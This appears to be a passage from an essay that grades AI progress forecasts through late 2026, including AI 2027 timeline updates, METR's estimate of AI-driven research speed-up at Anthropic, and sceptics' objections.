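Several people expected growth to slow, or at least not to speed up. The AI Futures Project predicted that training compute and research staff would grow more slowly after 2025, which would slow progress. According to Zvi, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and METR's own team didn't expect a substantial acceleration either. METR's time horizons show no slowdown in 2026, but that doesn't rule out a slowdown in 2027.

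### What sceptics have predicted

Marcus's forecast about the list of tasks is one of the few from sceptics that include a number and a date. The list comes from his bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. The forecast is hard to grade because somebody has to decide what counts as solving a task. His broader claim, that neural networks break down far from their training data, is even harder to grade because there is no agreed way to measure how far a task is from a company's secret training data.

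Narayanan and Kapoor predicted slow adoption but gave no rate. Newsroom America reports that METR's November results did not surprise Kapoor. This is consistent with his view, but a remark made after a result is weaker evidence than a forecast made before it. The survey of his collaborators before his own experiment was a proper test. Most of them expected the agents to fail at engineering, but the agents failed at judgment.

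Some of the clearest predictions against fast progress come from people who worry about it. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI about a 6% chance of coming true. It first defined "powerful AI" more exactly, because Anthropic's forecast was too imprecise to test.

### The November 2026 update

The forecasters behind *AI 2027* have moved their predictions later and then earlier. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released in December 2025, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than their previous model had, largely because they now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. By April 2026, Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, had moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

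In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their forecasts slightly earlier again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They list weaknesses in forecasting from time horizons, including that nobody knows what horizon, if any, would amount to full automation of coding. They prefer to take the speed-up that AI gives programmers, subtract 1, and extrapolate the remainder exponentially.

When the speed-up is small, that method is sensitive to small changes in the estimates. Suppose AI speeds up work 1.2 times in May and 1.7 times in November. The excess over 1 grows from 0.2 to 0.7, so it doubles every 3.3 months. If the May figure were 1.4, the doubling time would be more than seven months.

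On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define its arrival roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the best human researchers without AI. Lifland's median had previously been about 2030, and Kokotajlo had given even odds of arrival before 2029. The group also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

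The main cause was METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which Lifland and colleagues derived the 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the probability of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%. Lifland and colleagues then tried several ways of extrapolating.

| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| Straight-line growth in research taste (skill at choosing experiments) | July or September 2027 |
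| Exponential growth in the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Trend in how much research Anthropic's AI leads | Late 2027 |
| Growth in research speed-up per point on Epoch's index | July or December 2027 |
| Existing model, keeping only trajectories that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of these methods depend on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's data. The last method also keeps only the model's most extreme trajectories, since the model had given the result less than a 4% chance, and the authors were still trying to work out why it had been wrong. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the model's predicted arrival moved later.

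Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings before changing his mind. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he makes three main objections.

- The assessment covers only the automation of AI research. Going from there to AI that beats experts at everything may require data from other fields that AI research can't supply.
- METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a major cause, but not faster growth in the computing power that researchers use for experiments. Tadepalli thinks Anthropic would be foolish not to give more of it to researchers whom AI had made more productive. In a model by Greenblatt, doubling the growth of experimental compute raises the pace of progress 1.24 times with no extra help from AI.
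- The speed-ups that Anthropic staff report imply absurd choices. If AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models.

The last objection assumes that research scales in a particular way. Tadepalli's figures fit a rule in which making everyone *s* times faster is equivalent to having *s*² times as many people, so a 7-fold speed-up is equivalent to a 49-fold increase in staff. OpenAI's staff would give up 40% of headcount to keep the latest models, which by the same rule implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. In Greenblatt's model, that speed-up increases the overall pace 1.10 to 1.12-fold.

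These numbers don't fully explain the acceleration. Multiplying 1.24 by 1.12 gives about 1.4, which is within the range METR considers plausible for the whole acceleration but well short of its estimate of 1.9. If compute accounts for a factor of 1.24, AI and other causes must still account for a factor of about 1.5. Tadepalli's objections therefore lower the estimated speed-up from AI without showing that it is small. He expects it to be larger than OpenAI's survey implies.

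He also points out that Google DeepMind's latest public models have nearly caught up with those of OpenAI and Anthropic. If access to better internal models were decisive, Google DeepMind, which is thought to have weaker ones, should have fallen further behind. But he grants that the internal gap may not have closed.

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) points out that METR has close ties to the industry and that the assessment appeared about two weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public. These points are a reason to want the redacted evidence, but they don't identify an error. Even worried observers disagree with the update. Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50% and thinks many people are only now accepting evidence they should have accepted months ago.

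Some of the new warnings are too vague to grade. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, as seeing "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or someone will overthrow the government. He gives no numerical probability, so six months without either event would neither confirm nor refute his prediction. The article notes that most people in the same community expect such extreme risks to be years away.

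### Which side the record favours

People who expected rapid growth have been more accurate about the slope so far. Horizons have grown about twice as fast as METR's long-run trend implied, and the plateau that some people expected in 2025 or 2026 has not appeared. The steepest forecasts were also wrong, since *AI 2027* predicted horizons of weeks or months by now. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) separates the direction of the claims made by people who expect fast progress from their speed and scale. The record so far is much better evidence for the direction than for an explosion in 2027.

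Neither side was clearly right about whether gains in coding would transfer to other work. Agents have improved at freelance projects, office work and Epoch's internal tasks, which counts against the view that gains stay within software. But they remain far worse at much of that work than at coding, and the *AI 2027* team concedes that in 2025 AI helped much less with the rest of AI research than with coding. Few people on either side predicted how quickly other fields would follow.

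Sceptics have been more accurate about reliability, at least about its level so far. In October, OpenAI's agents finished fewer than half of its two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, and Naam finds real-task horizons more than 100 times shorter than the original *AI 2027* scenario implied, though some of that gap comes from measuring human time differently. But the success rate on the OpenAI tasks had doubled since March, so a claim that agents are unreliable must specify a date and task length to be testable.

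The evidence from real-world use depends on the measure. Revenue has run ahead of the forecast in *AI 2027*, and the *AI 2027* team says the lead has grown since it graded the forecast. The scenario also had a leading company worth $2.5 trillion by 2026, but Anthropic sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion when it went public in November. Software releases have risen only slightly compared with the amount of code written, which is consistent with slow diffusion but also with a short delay before companies reorganize around the tools. To distinguish these explanations, Narayanan and Kapoor and their opponents would all have to state how much of a job's work agents will do without help by a particular year.
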